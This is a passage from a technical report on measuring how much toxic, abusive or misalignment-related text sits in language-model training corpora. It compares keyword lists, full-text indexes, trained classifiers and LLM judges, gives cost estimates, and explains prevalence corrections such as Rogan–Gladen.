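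Dialect causes a similar problem. Earlier studies had found that detectors overrate the toxicity of African American English, and Gehman and colleagues checked whether this held for their own data. They used a separate tool to estimate how likely each text was to be in African American English, and found that this estimate correlated positively with Perspective's toxicity score, at 0.16 for the first halves of sentences from OpenWebText and 0.21 for the second halves. These correlations are weak, and alone they can't show that the flags were wrong, because nobody read the texts to see which were abusive. Together with the earlier studies, they make it likely that some of what an audit counts as toxic is ordinary speech by Black Americans.

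Errors of this kind inflate the total and can also affect models trained on filtered text. A developer who removes everything Perspective flags may also remove text by African American authors, and Gehman and colleagues warn that the resulting model could work less well for people who write similarly. Comparing a new classifier with Perspective doesn't reveal these errors, because a classifier that made the same mistakes about dialect would agree with it just as closely. The toxicity classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), for example, had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective on 50,000 Common Crawl documents, which its developers took as a sign of high agreement.

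### Abusive words in the Apertus training data

Perspective and the other classifiers discussed so far were mostly tested on English. In *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) searched for abusive words in several languages. They built a full-text index, which works much like a search engine, of 8.6 trillion of the 15.2 trillion tokens in the training data for Apertus, an open family of Swiss language models. They took the words from two lists, the List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words and a dictionary called Weaponized Words.

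| Language | Terms on the Bad Words list | Documents with a match (millions) | Terms on the Weaponized Words list | Documents with a match (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 403 | 661.6 | 592 | 1,245.8 |
| French | 91 | 202.5 | 44 | 16.8 |
| Italian | 168 | 18.5 | 21 | 1.6 |
| German | 66 | 14.9 | 31 | 9.9 |

In French, the Bad Words list matches twelve times as many documents as Weaponized Words, while in English it matches about half as many. Most of the French matches come from three vulgar French words, *con*, *péter* and *bitte*. But the search ignores case and accents, so *péter* also matches the name Peter. *Bitte* is also German for "please", and *con* means "with" in Italian and Spanish. So many of the matches are probably harmless, especially if the search included text in other languages.

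The English matches have a similar problem, since the three most common terms from the Bad Words list, "sex", "sexual" and "sexually", also appear in medical advice and court reports. Words for dying and killing are among the most common Weaponized Words matches in several languages. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues acknowledge that most of the frequent terms are general words and developers couldn't remove every document that contains them without severely harming the model.

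They report counts instead of shares, arguing that what a model memorizes depends on how often a text appears in its training data. But without the number of documents in each language, a reader cannot tell whether French text is more abusive than German text or whether there is just more of it. The counts also depend on whether the index keeps duplicates. About 68% of the documents in the high-quality European part of the data were duplicates, because its makers had deliberately put back up to eight copies of good pages. A single page with a listed word could therefore count once or eight times.

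## Keyword lists and full-text search

The simplest way to look for AI-related text in a corpus is to count the documents that contain certain words. Anyone can repeat such a count and see exactly why a document matched. Search tools now cover several of the open corpora, so counting takes little effort. It is harder to choose words that find most of the relevant documents without also matching many irrelevant ones.

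### How to count a term in trillions of tokens

The most direct method is to test every document in the corpus against a pattern. The software behind *What's In My Big Data?* divides a corpus into pieces, counts the matches in each and adds up the results. It can process more than 35 terabytes on one large machine. A scan can use any pattern a programmer can write, but every new search term requires another pass through all the text. Counting every phrase in advance would take too much storage. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, put the size of a table of five-token phrases alone at 28 terabytes for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, and such tables grow almost exponentially with phrase length.

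An index makes repeated passes unnecessary. Elasticsearch, the search engine behind both *What's In My Big Data?* and the Apertus searches, builds an inverted index, which resembles the index at the back of a book. For the Apertus data, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The program removes web formatting and splits each document into words.
2. It changes capitals to lower case and accented letters to plain ones, so that "Robot" and "robot" become the same word.
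3. For every word, it stores a list of the documents that contain it and the word's positions in each.
4. To count a word, it looks up the list and counts the documents on it.
5. To count a phrase, it takes the documents that appear on the lists of all its words and keeps those in which the words stand side by side in the right order.

An auditor can set a phrase search to allow one word between the terms, so that a search for "rogue robot" also finds "rogue military robot". Elasticsearch can also tolerate misspellings and combine terms with AND, OR and NOT.

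Altemir Mariñas and colleagues needed 144 hours to index the 12.7 terabytes of English web text and 408 hours to index 2.7 terabytes in other European languages. They attribute the difference to the variety of alphabets, accents and spelling rules. The whole project, including trial runs, took less than 0.1% of the computing power used to train Apertus. Because the index covers only part of the training data, a term missing from the search results may still occur in the rest.

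Infini-gram, the tool that Liu and colleagues built, uses a suffix array instead. This is a list of every position in the corpus, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Suppose that the entire corpus is "the robot lied and the robot left". It has seven starting points:

| Place in the list | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | and the robot left |
| 2 | 7 | left |
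| 3 | 3 | lied and the robot left |
| 4 | 6 | robot left |
| 5 | 2 | robot lied and the robot left |
| 6 | 5 | the robot left |
| 7 | 1 | the robot lied and the robot left |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. "The robot" takes up places 6 and 7, so it occurs 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 times. To find each end, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain that end, and repeats. About 40 halvings are enough for a trillion tokens. Since the program only has to find the ends, a phrase that occurs a million times takes no longer to count than one that occurs twice.

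The index needs 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its place in the list. The index of RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens takes up about 10 terabytes, and one machine built it in two days. Counting a phrase then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, and a phrase of 1,000 tokens takes about as long as one of two. In one example, "Artificial Intelligence, A Modern" occurs 42 times in a trillion-token corpus, always followed by "Approach", the last word of a well-known textbook's title. Liu and colleagues indexed C4, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma and opened the indexes to the public through a web page. An auditor can also subtract the index of a filtered corpus from that of the raw corpus to count how often a phrase occurred in the text that the filter removed.

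Infini-gram only finds exact sequences of tokens, so "Robot", "robot" and "robots" require separate searches. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues consider this a serious drawback and add that it makes logical operators harder to use, though infini-gram can retrieve documents with combinations of AND and OR. However, exact matching can separate Anthropic, the AI company, from the adjective "anthropic", which a search that ignores capitals cannot. By default, infini-gram counts occurrences and full-text search counts documents, so a novel that mentions its robot 500 times adds 500 to infini-gram's count but only one to the document count.

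Neither index helps an auditor discover words they haven't thought of. Listing a corpus's most frequent phrases doesn't help much either, because these are mostly boilerplate and punctuation. *What's In My Big Data?* found that ten question marks in a row was one of the most common 10-grams in C4, with 9 million occurrences.

### The blocklist of Tice and colleagues

Tice and colleagues hand-wrote a blocklist of 685 terms in nine categories to compare a model trained without AI discourse with an ordinary one.

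| Category | Terms | Examples | When a match flags the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science-fiction agents | 32 | HAL 9000, Skynet, GLaDOS | Always |
| AI safety organisations | 29 | MIRI, Redwood Research | Always |
| AI companies | 9 | OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind | Always |
| General AI terms | 151 | LLM, RLHF, transformer | Always |
| Intelligent entities | 128 | ai, robot, autonomous system | Together with a term from any row below |
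| Negative verbs | 172 | kills, manipulates, deceives | Together with an intelligent entity |
| Negative adjectives | 112 | dangerous, misaligned, evil | Together with an intelligent entity |
| Negative nouns | 19 | goals, consciousness | Together with an intelligent entity |
| Existential-risk terms | 33 | existential risk, extinction | Together with an intelligent entity |

RLHF is a post-training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and GLaDOS is the murderous computer in the video game *Portal*. Any one of the 221 terms in the first four rows is enough to flag a document. The other terms flag a document only in pairs. The word "robot" alone is not enough, but a page about a robot that kills its owner is flagged because it also contains "kills". Each pair combines one of 128 entity terms with one of 336 other terms,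 which gives 43,008 possible pairs, and the two terms can be anywhere in the document.

The list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. Keyword pairs accounted for most flagged documents, but the most frequent individual triggers were technical terms such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks", presumably because the pair matches were spread over thousands of combinations.

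The 9.30% is apparently a share of tokens, since 453.5 billion of the 500 billion pretraining tokens remained after filtering. The paper reports that 46.6 billion of the 50 billion midtraining tokens remained, which would mean the list flagged only 6.8%. The 46.6 billion may be a misprint for 46.06 billion, which fits the reported 7.88%.

### Why the flagged share is not the amount of misalignment discourse

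Tice and colleagues favored recall over precision, which suited their experiment. They replaced removed pages with other text from the same corpus, so removing a harmless page by mistake mattered little, but every missed page about hostile AI would have weakened the comparison. They state that the list is probably unsuitable for training commercial models. It is even less suitable for measuring misalignment discourse.

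The total also depends on a limit they chose. They aimed to flag less than 10% of the training data while catching every example of misalignment discourse in a set of labelled documents, and the result came in just under that limit. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* used a blocklist for knowledge relevant to biological weapons and removed about 10% of its training data. AI and biological weapons are unlikely to take up similar shares of the web, so the similar totals more likely reflect how broadly the makers of both lists chose their terms.

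Some pairs of terms have little to do with misbehaviour. "Goals" counts as a negative noun, so any page containing both "ai" and "goals" is flagged, including a company's announcement that AI will help it meet its sales goals. Many of the terms also have other meanings, which the search cannot tell apart by capitalization because it ignores case.

| Term or pair | Intended meaning | Other text that would match |
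|---|---|---|
| transformer | A type of neural network | Electrical substations, toy robots, the film series |
| LLM | Large language model | The Master of Laws degree |
| Anthropic | The AI company | The anthropic principle in cosmology |
| MIRI | The research institute | The city of Miri in Malaysia |
| ai + goals | An AI system with aims of its own | Cattle farming, where AI is artificial insemination and herds have breeding goals |
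| agents + risk | Autonomous AI systems | Insurance agents |
| MI + risk | Presumably machine intelligence | Heart disease, where MI is myocardial infarction |

"Transformers" and the last two pairs were among the list's twenty most frequent triggers. DCLM's web pages end in 2022, when few people outside computer science were writing about neural transformers, so many of the matches were probably about something else. Tice and colleagues also report that biology and ecology were among the main subjects of the flagged text. Words such as "agents" and "extinction" may be the reason, since an article on biological pest control could easily contain both.

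Long documents add to the problem because the two words of a pair can be far apart. The longest document in The Pile is an encyclopaedia of the social sciences with 28 million tokens, which would almost certainly contain some of the 43,008 pairs. An auditor could reduce these matches by requiring both words to occur in the same sentence. The rule has to match whole words, at least for short terms, because otherwise "ai" would also match "said" and "again" and the list would flag far more than 9.30%.

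Requiring two matches works better when each one is long and distinctive, because two whole sentences rarely appear in the same document by chance, while words like "ai" and "goals" often do. *What's In My Big Data?* used this approach to look for test questions in training corpora. It only considered tests in which each question consists of at least two texts, because a document that contains them together probably got them from the test.

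How often a pattern is wrong also depends on the corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* searched ten corpora for email addresses and phone numbers, and checked 100 random matches from each corpus by hand to see how many were real. For email addresses, the precision was 99% in C4 and 43% in The Pile. For phone numbers, it was 94% in RedPajama and 7% in LAION-2B-en, a collection of image captions. The precision of words like "transformer" probably varies too, and should be higher in computer-science papers than on general web pages. An auditor who wants to correct a flagged share for false positives therefore needs a precision figure from the same corpus.

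### Does the list find nearly all misalignment discourse?

Tice and colleagues meant the list to catch all 230 documents they had put in the misalignment class, and they say that it captures "nearly all negative portrayals of AI" in the corpora. If the 230 documents were a random sample of the misalignment discourse in DCLM, catching all of them would show with 95% confidence that the list misses no more than about 1.3% of such text, because a list that missed more would be unlikely to catch all 230.

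But the documents in the test are not a random sample, because most of them came from sources rich in alignment-relevant text. A keyword list that contains science-fiction terms easily catches pages that were found by those terms. LessWrong posts and safety papers are also easy to catch, because they use specialist vocabulary like "misaligned" and "superintelligence". A short story on a hobbyist's website may use none of these words, and the way the documents were gathered would not bring it into the test.

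Tice and colleagues also aimed for 100% recall on these same documents while writing the list, so a perfect score would show mainly that they had added enough terms. A fair test would use documents that played no part in writing the list and that someone had found without keywords, for example by reading a random selection of stories.

Even a low rate of relevant text among the unflagged documents could matter, because there are so many of them. Suppose the list flags 9,300 of 100,000 documents, and misalignment discourse makes up 1% of the flagged documents and 0.1% of the others. The flagged documents would include 93 relevant ones and the other 90,700 would include about 91, so the list would miss almost half of the relevant documents. These rates are invented, but a test set like this one cannot rule them out. To do so, people would have to read a large sample of the unflagged documents.

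### Stories without the expected words

Fiction is especially easy to miss, because authors often give an AI a name and let readers work out what it is. Serial novels on the web make this worse, because each chapter usually has its own URL and so counts as a separate document. An author may explain in the first chapter that Vera is the ship's AI, then use only her name in the twelfth, when she locks the crew out of the airlock. A keyword list might flag the first chapter, where Vera has done nothing harmful, and miss the twelfth.

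Broader terms would catch more of these stories but also many irrelevant pages. Adding "computer" to the list of intelligent entities would flag any page that mentions a computer and something dangerous, including most advice on computer viruses. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues faced a similar trade-off when searching the Apertus data for 17 substances from a book on chemical weapons. Their highest counts were for glycerine, nitric acid and hydrogen cyanide, which people mostly mention for reasons unrelated to weapons. Names clearly associated with weapons, such as bromopicrin, were much rarer.

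### Other languages

Bromopicrin and another rare name also turned up in substantial numbers outside English. Chemical names change relatively little between languages, but words about AI change more. French and Spanish speakers write "IA" for AI, and Germans write "KI". An English list applied to French text would find "robot", which is the same in both languages, but not "tue" (kills) or "dangereux" (dangerous), so the two-word rule would miss a story about a murderous robot. This hardly matters for DCLM, which is in English, but it would matter for RedPajama's second corpus, which has five languages.

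Translating the list creates new ambiguities. "IA" is also the postal abbreviation for Iowa, and "KI" is also the chemical formula for potassium iodide. People who read the language would need to check the translated list's precision separately.

### Changing vocabulary

A keyword list of current terms can miss older texts about AI, and corpora with old books or scanned articles contain a good deal of older vocabulary. In Ambrose Bierce's 1899 story "Moxon's Master", a chess-playing machine kills its inventor after losing a game. Karel Čapek only introduced the word "robot" in a 1920 play, and Bierce calls the machine an "automaton", so a list without that word could easily miss the story. In a 1965 essay that anticipated much of today's writing on superintelligence, the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "ultraintelligent machine".

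Newer terms cause the opposite problem. Tice and colleagues wrote their list after ChatGPT had made terms like "LLM" and "RLHF" common, but applied it to web pages from before 2023, where "RLHF" is rare and "LLM" often refers to the law degree. "LLM" has probably become a much more precise sign of AI discourse since then. If an auditor runs the same list over snapshots from different years, the flagged share can change because words have gained new meanings, even if the share of text about AI stays the same.

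## Trained classifiers and language-model judges

A keyword search for "LLM" can match both law degrees and language models because it ignores the surrounding words. Trained classifiers and LLM judges use that context, but tools that use more context cost more to run. On many tasks the best judges now agree with people about as well as people agree with each other, but having one label every document in a corpus can cost more than training a small model on it. Auditors therefore mostly train cheap classifiers on a judge's labels, or use a cheap filter to choose which documents the judge labels.

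### From word counts to written criteria

Among methods more capable than a keyword list, bag-of-words classifiers such as the free program fastText need the least computation. FastText uses labelled examples to learn a set of numbers for each word and, optionally, each pair of neighbouring words. It averages these numbers over a document and computes a score from the average, which discards most of the word order. "The robot killed the captain" and "the captain killed the robot" contain the same words, and the only pairs they don't share are "robot killed" and "captain killed". Because of the averaging, a long novel in which the ship's computer turns on the crew near the end will also score much like any other novel set on a ship.

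A fine-tuned encoder is a small neural network that developers train first on general text and then on labelled examples. Its representation of each word depends on the surrounding words, so it can learn to tell the two sentences apart. But its input length is limited. ModernBERT, a widely used encoder from 2024, accepts at most 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words.

An LLM judge needs no training examples, because its instructions are in the prompt. An auditor can specify, for instance, that a document counts only if the AI system itself does the deceiving or harming. Many current judges can take an entire novel as input. However, LLM judges are expensive to run, and their results depend on how the auditor words the criteria.

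| Tool | What it uses | Rough cost per million documents | Weakness on a theme spread through a long text |
|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Words and neighbouring pairs | Under $5 | The average hides the theme |
| Fine-tuned encoder | Words in context, up to a few thousand tokens | $3 to $200 | It scores each piece of the text in isolation |
| LLM judge | The text and written criteria | $1,400 to $6,600 | The result depends on how much of the theme the prompt requires |

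### What a million documents cost

The judge's price in the table comes from *LittleLearner*, by Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026). To train a model only on text suitable for American elementary schools, they had to sort FineWeb-Edu, an educational selection from FineWeb, by school grade. Their judge was Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models. A single optimised prompt cost $0.0017 per sample, and running all their prompts and combining the answers cost $0.0066. Running all the prompts on FineWeb-Edu's 6.95 billion samples would have cost about $45.9 million, so they labelled a small part and trained classifiers on it.

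At the same prices, or $0.0017 per document, labelling the 410 million DCLM documents (500 billion tokens) on which EleutherAI trained the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost about $697,000. That is more than the $476,000 compute contract for all of the project's pretraining runs. The estimate assumes that these documents, which average about 1,200 tokens, are similar in length to the samples that Li, Zeller and colleagues labelled, and it will change with prices.

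An encoder is much cheaper, though published figures vary widely. In EleutherAI's project, ModernBERT scored only documents that a keyword list had selected, about 43 million of them if the run covered both pretraining and midtraining data. The run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors. That is 67 processor-hours per million documents, or about $200 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. But if the processors ran as fast as H100s did in training, the number of operations the team reports for the classifier would take less than one processor-hour per million documents, or about $3. Li, Zeller and colleagues put the cost of ModernBERT at 50 times that of fastText.

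A random sample is enough to estimate a category's share of a corpus. A judge can label a million randomly chosen documents for $1,700, and a category that makes up 0.1% of documents would appear about 1,000 times among them. Finding the category's documents, for example to remove them or to see which websites they come from, requires labelling the whole corpus.

### How accurate the tools are

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) compared several types of classifier for finding text that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A judge based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an F1 of 0.96, and a much smaller language model that they fine-tuned on labelled examples had an F1 of 0.94. A fastText classifier did worse than both.

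The judge's narrow lead probably doesn't carry over to real corpora. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written the test documents, by answering harmless and harmful exam questions. When Chen and colleagues filtered real pretraining documents, adding the judge as a second step after the small model made the filter worse. They suspect that real documents differ from the synthetic ones, and that examples conveyed their definition of harm better than a prompt could.

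EleutherAI measured how many false positives a keyword list leaves for a classifier to remove. Its list of biology terms found 98% of the relevant documents in a test set of scientific papers and rewritten versions of them, with 58% precision. Precision fell to 44% when the test set also included web pages. In the midtraining data, the list alone flagged 9.36% of documents. Adding a ModernBERT classifier reduced this to 4.96% with a cut-off of 0.0105 on a 0-to-1 scale, and to 2.02% with a cut-off of 0.5. The team chose the lower cut-off for filtering because it preferred removing too much to removing too little, but using that cut-off to estimate how much relevant text a corpus contains would inflate the estimate.

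### Whether judges agree with people

In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question, such as whether a text concerns fiscal policy, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts for each question. They labelled the texts themselves, without discussing them, and gave 13 language models the same instructions. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but can compare more than two annotators.

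On the seven questions where the three researchers agreed most, their alpha averaged 0.61. Every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an average alpha with the researchers of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven questions, alpha was 0.28 among the researchers and between 0.29 and 0.44 for the same models. Annotators who had trained together would probably have agreed more, so the models would have had a higher level of agreement to match.

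The models also had trouble with the same texts as the people. On the better seven questions, the models' average agreement with the third researcher was about 0.89 where the other two agreed and 0.66 where they disagreed. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a judge's disagreement with a human label is often a sign that the text or the instructions are ambiguous, and doesn't by itself show that the judge is wrong.

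Smaller studies of chatbot behaviour report similar agreement between judges and people. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which scored chatbot answers for undesirable behaviour, kappa was 0.71 between the judge and six annotators and 0.76 between the annotators, though the latter figure rests on only 90 comparisons. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge to classify what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user disputed it. Kappa was 0.52 between judge and expert and 0.54 between two experts.

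Despite these two seemingly good numbers, when both experts gave a response the same label, the judge gave that label only 44.9% of the time. The task had four possible outcomes, and the figure rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged them into keeping or dropping the claim. A judge may therefore disagree with an expert about as often as two experts disagree with each other, even if it draws the lines between categories in different places. For counts of AI-related text, a yes-or-no question is probably safer than a fine scale, and an auditor should separately check the judge on texts where people agree.

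### Why diffuse themes are harder than hazardous knowledge

Hazardous knowledge is relatively easy to find because it has its own vocabulary. EleutherAI's list contains terms like "phlebovirus" and "t4 dna ligase". The team kept a term only if at least 40% of its appearances in a collection of biology papers were in papers on potentially dangerous biology. A single passage about making a virus more transmissible is also enough to make a document relevant. But a story in which an AI slowly wins its crew's trust in order to betray them may contain no specialist terms and no single passage that reveals the plot.

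Results from Nakamura and colleagues' 14 questions suggest that people, too, agree more easily on a text's subject than on its tone. Alpha among the three researchers was 0.75 for taxes and 0.73 for fiscal policy, but 0.46 for moral rhetoric and slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. The pattern isn't strict, since they agreed most on negative campaigning, at 0.87.

Length makes diffuse themes harder still. An average book in The Pile's largest book collection has about 160,000 tokens, or twenty times ModernBERT's limit. If an auditor simply cuts off the text at the limit, the classifier scores only the first 5% of the book. There are two common ways around this, and each causes its own errors:

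- *Flagging a document if any piece of it passes the cut-off.* EleutherAI did this, and it makes sense for dangerous biology. But the chapter in which Vera locks out her crew may not mention that she is an AI, so no single piece would pass. Long documents also get flagged too often, as in the toxicity audit that counted any document with one flagged sentence.
- *Averaging over the pieces.* Johnson and colleagues scored passages of three sentences and averaged them for each document. This works for describing a document's general style, but a single paragraph about a murderous computer would hardly affect the average of a long essay.

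A language-model judge that can read the whole book avoids this choice, but it costs more to run on longer books. The prompt writer then has to specify whether one chapter about a hostile AI makes a long family saga count as misalignment discourse.

Satire and quotation are hard to label because the writer's view differs from what the words state. A parody of an AI company's announcement may promise that its product will "lovingly supervise" humanity, and an essay against manipulative AI systems may quote pages of manipulative chatbot replies. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) offers indirect evidence on such cases. People and language models marked evaluative language in sentences, and both agreed too poorly for their labels to train a classifier. One lesson was that the instructions must state whether to mark implicit judgements, explicit ones or both, which matters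 for satire because its judgements are nearly always implicit.

The researchers also struggled to check labels because they couldn't tell which words an annotator had reacted to. An auditor could avoid this by asking the judge to copy out the passage that decided each label. There seem to be no published tests of judges on satire about AI, or on essays that quote the AI behaviour they criticise. The closest evidence is that GPT-4 tends to mistake rebuttals of hate speech for hate speech.

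### How the prompt moves the boundary

Small changes in a category's wording can add or remove whole groups of texts. "An AI system causes harm" would include a news report about a faulty medical program, while "an AI system chooses to cause harm" would exclude it. Nakamura and colleagues varied their prompts and found that, for most models, the labels changed more on texts that human annotators had disagreed about. Telling a model what role to play mattered little compared with giving it explicit rules.

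They also rewrote the instructions for one of the least reliable questions, which asked whether a text discusses the domestic politics of a rival country. They added clearer definitions, rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54 to 0.64 with them. Two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse with the longer instructions, so an auditor who uses a small judge to save money may have to keep the criteria simple.

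Better instructions don't settle every case, so Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. The low end counts every ambiguous text as "no", and the high end counts every one as "yes". If 20 of 10,000 documents clearly contain misalignment discourse and another 30 are ambiguous, the share is between 0.2% and 0.5%. Disagreement between judges can help to find the ambiguous documents, though people should check a sample of them.

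### Training small models on a judge's labels

Auditors can apply a judge's criteria at a classifier's speed by distillation, which means training a small model to reproduce a large one's labels. Wettig and colleagues built the WebOrganizer classifiers this way, training an encoder of 140 million parameters on a million labels from a small Llama model and then on 80,000 better labels from Llama 3.1 405B. The encoder was still too slow for the web text behind the Allen Institute's later models. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes distilling it into fastText to sort a pool of 8 trillion tokens. The fastText version labels topics but not formats. Its loss of word order probably harms topic labels less than format labels.

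Distillation seems to lose little accuracy. Johnson and colleagues had Google's Gemma 4 label 25,000 passages and trained RoBERTa, an older encoder, on those labels. On the five-point ratings of characters and settings, alpha with human labels averaged 0.71 for the three large models tested and 0.68 for the distilled one, close to the agreement among the annotators. On judgements about events, the annotators' F1 was 0.90, compared with 0.78 for the large models and 0.75 for the distilled one. The lower scores on events matter for misalignment discourse, because whether an AI caused a death depends on how events relate.

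A distilled classifier copies the judge's mistakes, and its accuracy depends on which examples the judge labels. Li, Zeller and colleagues trained a classifier only on examples that Gemini and Llama labeled the same way, and it was less accurate than one trained on Gemini's labels alone. They suspect that this filtering removed the borderline examples, which help a classifier learn where the boundary lies.

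The training examples should also cover the kinds of text in the corpus. EleutherAI's expert-labelled documents were almost all scientific papers, so EleutherAI had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles. The team also added about 75,000 web pages that Llama 3.3 70B had labelled. A classifier for misalignment discourse trained only on LessWrong posts might learn the forum's style and miss relevant text in other styles, such as a robot thriller.

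### Cheap filters first, a judge second

The usual design for a large corpus has several stages:

1. A keyword list or fastText classifier runs over every document, with a cut-off low enough to let doubtful cases through.
2. If many documents remain, an encoder removes the obvious false positives.
3. An LLM judge labels what is left by the full written criteria.
4. People check a sample of the judge's labels.

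EleutherAI's list flagged any document containing at least two of its 6,178 terms, which came to 8.42% of the pretraining documents. A language-model judge could label these 34.5 million documents for about $59,000 at $0.0017 each, a twelfth of the price of labelling everything. The blocklist of Tice and colleagues could similarly serve as the first stage of a search for misalignment discourse.

The drawback is that later stages cannot recover a document that the first stage missed. If the first stage lets through 80% of the relevant documents and the judge recognises 90% of those, the pipeline finds 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%. The 98% recall of EleutherAI's list is weak evidence about such losses on the web, because its test set, like that of Tice and colleagues, favoured documents that the list could easily catch. The papers came from the same collection as those that had supplied the terms, and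 the list had already flagged all the web pages.

Classifiers can also miss some kinds of text more than others. The pipeline of Li, Zeller and colleagues combined a word-difficulty rule, fastText, ModernBERT and several smaller filters. On a test set of 460 passages with known school grades, it kept no text above elementary level but rejected 65% of the elementary passages. The rejected passages were longer, with a median of 205 words compared with 115 for those it kept. These losses were acceptable for building a clean training set, but using the output to estimate how much elementary text the corpus contains would give about a third of the true amount and underrepresent longer texts. A similar bias in an audit of AI-related text would mostly remove fiction.

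An auditor can estimate how much relevant text the first stage misses by having the judge label a random sample of the documents it rejected. Labeling 100,000 documents would cost about $170. People would still have to read the documents the judge flagged, because false positives could easily outnumber the relevant ones.

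## From a flagged share to an estimate of prevalence

A flagged share includes false positives and leaves out whatever the labeller missed. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem when estimating how many people have a disease from how many test positive. Auditors can use their correction, but it works badly for rare categories, so people usually have to read samples of both the flagged and the unflagged documents in those cases.

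### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), after showing that the frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. It uses two properties of the labeller:

- Sensitivity is another name for recall, the share of documents in the category that the labeller flags.
- Specificity is the share of documents outside the category that the labeller correctly passes over. One minus the specificity is the false-positive rate.

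The labeller flags some documents that belong to the category and some that don't, so

flagged share = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Solving this for prevalence gives the correction:

prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the invented audit of 10,000 documents near the start of this report, the flagged share was 1.8%, the sensitivity 80% and the specificity 98.99%. The formula gives 0.0079 / 0.7899, or 1%, which is the true prevalence.

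The correction fails if the labeller flags relevant and irrelevant documents at the same rate, because the denominator is then zero. It also becomes unstable when the denominator is small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). For AI-related text, though, the rarity of the category is usually the bigger problem.

Suppose that 0.1% of documents contain misalignment discourse, and a labeller has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Out of 100,000 documents, it flags 90 of the 100 relevant ones and 999 of the 99,900 others. The flagged share is 1.09%, eleven times the true prevalence, and only 8% of the flagged documents are relevant. If the auditor knows both error rates exactly, the formula recovers 0.1%. But a slightly wrong specificity ruins the estimate:

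| Specificity the auditor assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | −0.01% |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |

An error in sensitivity does much less damage. If the auditor assumes 80% instead of 90%, the estimate only rises to 0.11%.

An auditor who measures the specificity on 10,000 irrelevant documents will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points, which is the size of the errors in the table. Reducing this to 0.01 points would take about a million labelled documents. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate the share of views that goes to content that breaks the platform's rules. They calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false.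 Their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured share. In the example above, the false-positive rate is more than nine tenths of the measured share.

A small validation sample can make a corrected prevalence very uncertain. In one medical example, *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues corrected rapid HIV test results from a survey of 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve women, or 5.3%, tested positive, and the corrected prevalence was 2.4%. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically is from the true value, was 3.7 percentage points. Most of this uncertainty came from the estimate of specificity, which was based on 32 people without HIV, one of whom had tested positive.

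A negative estimate means that the error rates don't fit the flagged share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether comments by different reviewers were similar, sets such results to zero. That convention is reasonable, but the zero is not evidence that the category is absent. Neither is a labeller's failure to flag anything. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an LLM judge that screened conversations with automated agents and flagged nothing in one batch. No correction could recover the true rate of problems because there were no flags to correct.

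*Catching One in Five* also points out that sensitivity must be measured in the same unit as the flagged share. Its judge caught about a fifth of the problem patterns, but the formula needed the share of problem conversational turns it caught. A corpus auditor could easily mismatch the units in the same way. The 9.30% that Tice and colleagues report is apparently a share of tokens, but they tested their keyword list's recall on whole documents. Since a keyword list flags long documents more readily, its recall by tokens is probably different.

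### How much people would have to read

An auditor could avoid the labeller's errors by having people read a random sample of the corpus. But at a prevalence of 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 documents would contain only one relevant document on average and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

The uncertainty depends mainly on how many relevant documents the readers find. The standard error, as a fraction of the estimate, is roughly one divided by the square root of that number. With 100 relevant documents it is 10%, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 20% either side of the estimate. To find 100 at a prevalence of 0.1%, readers would have to read about 100,000 documents. At a minute each, that is about 1,670 hours, or ten months of full-time work for one person.

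A sample with no relevant documents still sets an upper limit on prevalence. If the prevalence is p, the chance of finding no relevant documents in a random sample of n is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If readers find nothing relevant in 3,000 random documents, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the prevalence is at most 0.1%.

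### Reading flagged and unflagged documents separately

Keyword lists and classifiers are more useful for dividing a corpus than for measuring it. Every relevant document is either flagged or unflagged, so the prevalence is the sum of the two parts:

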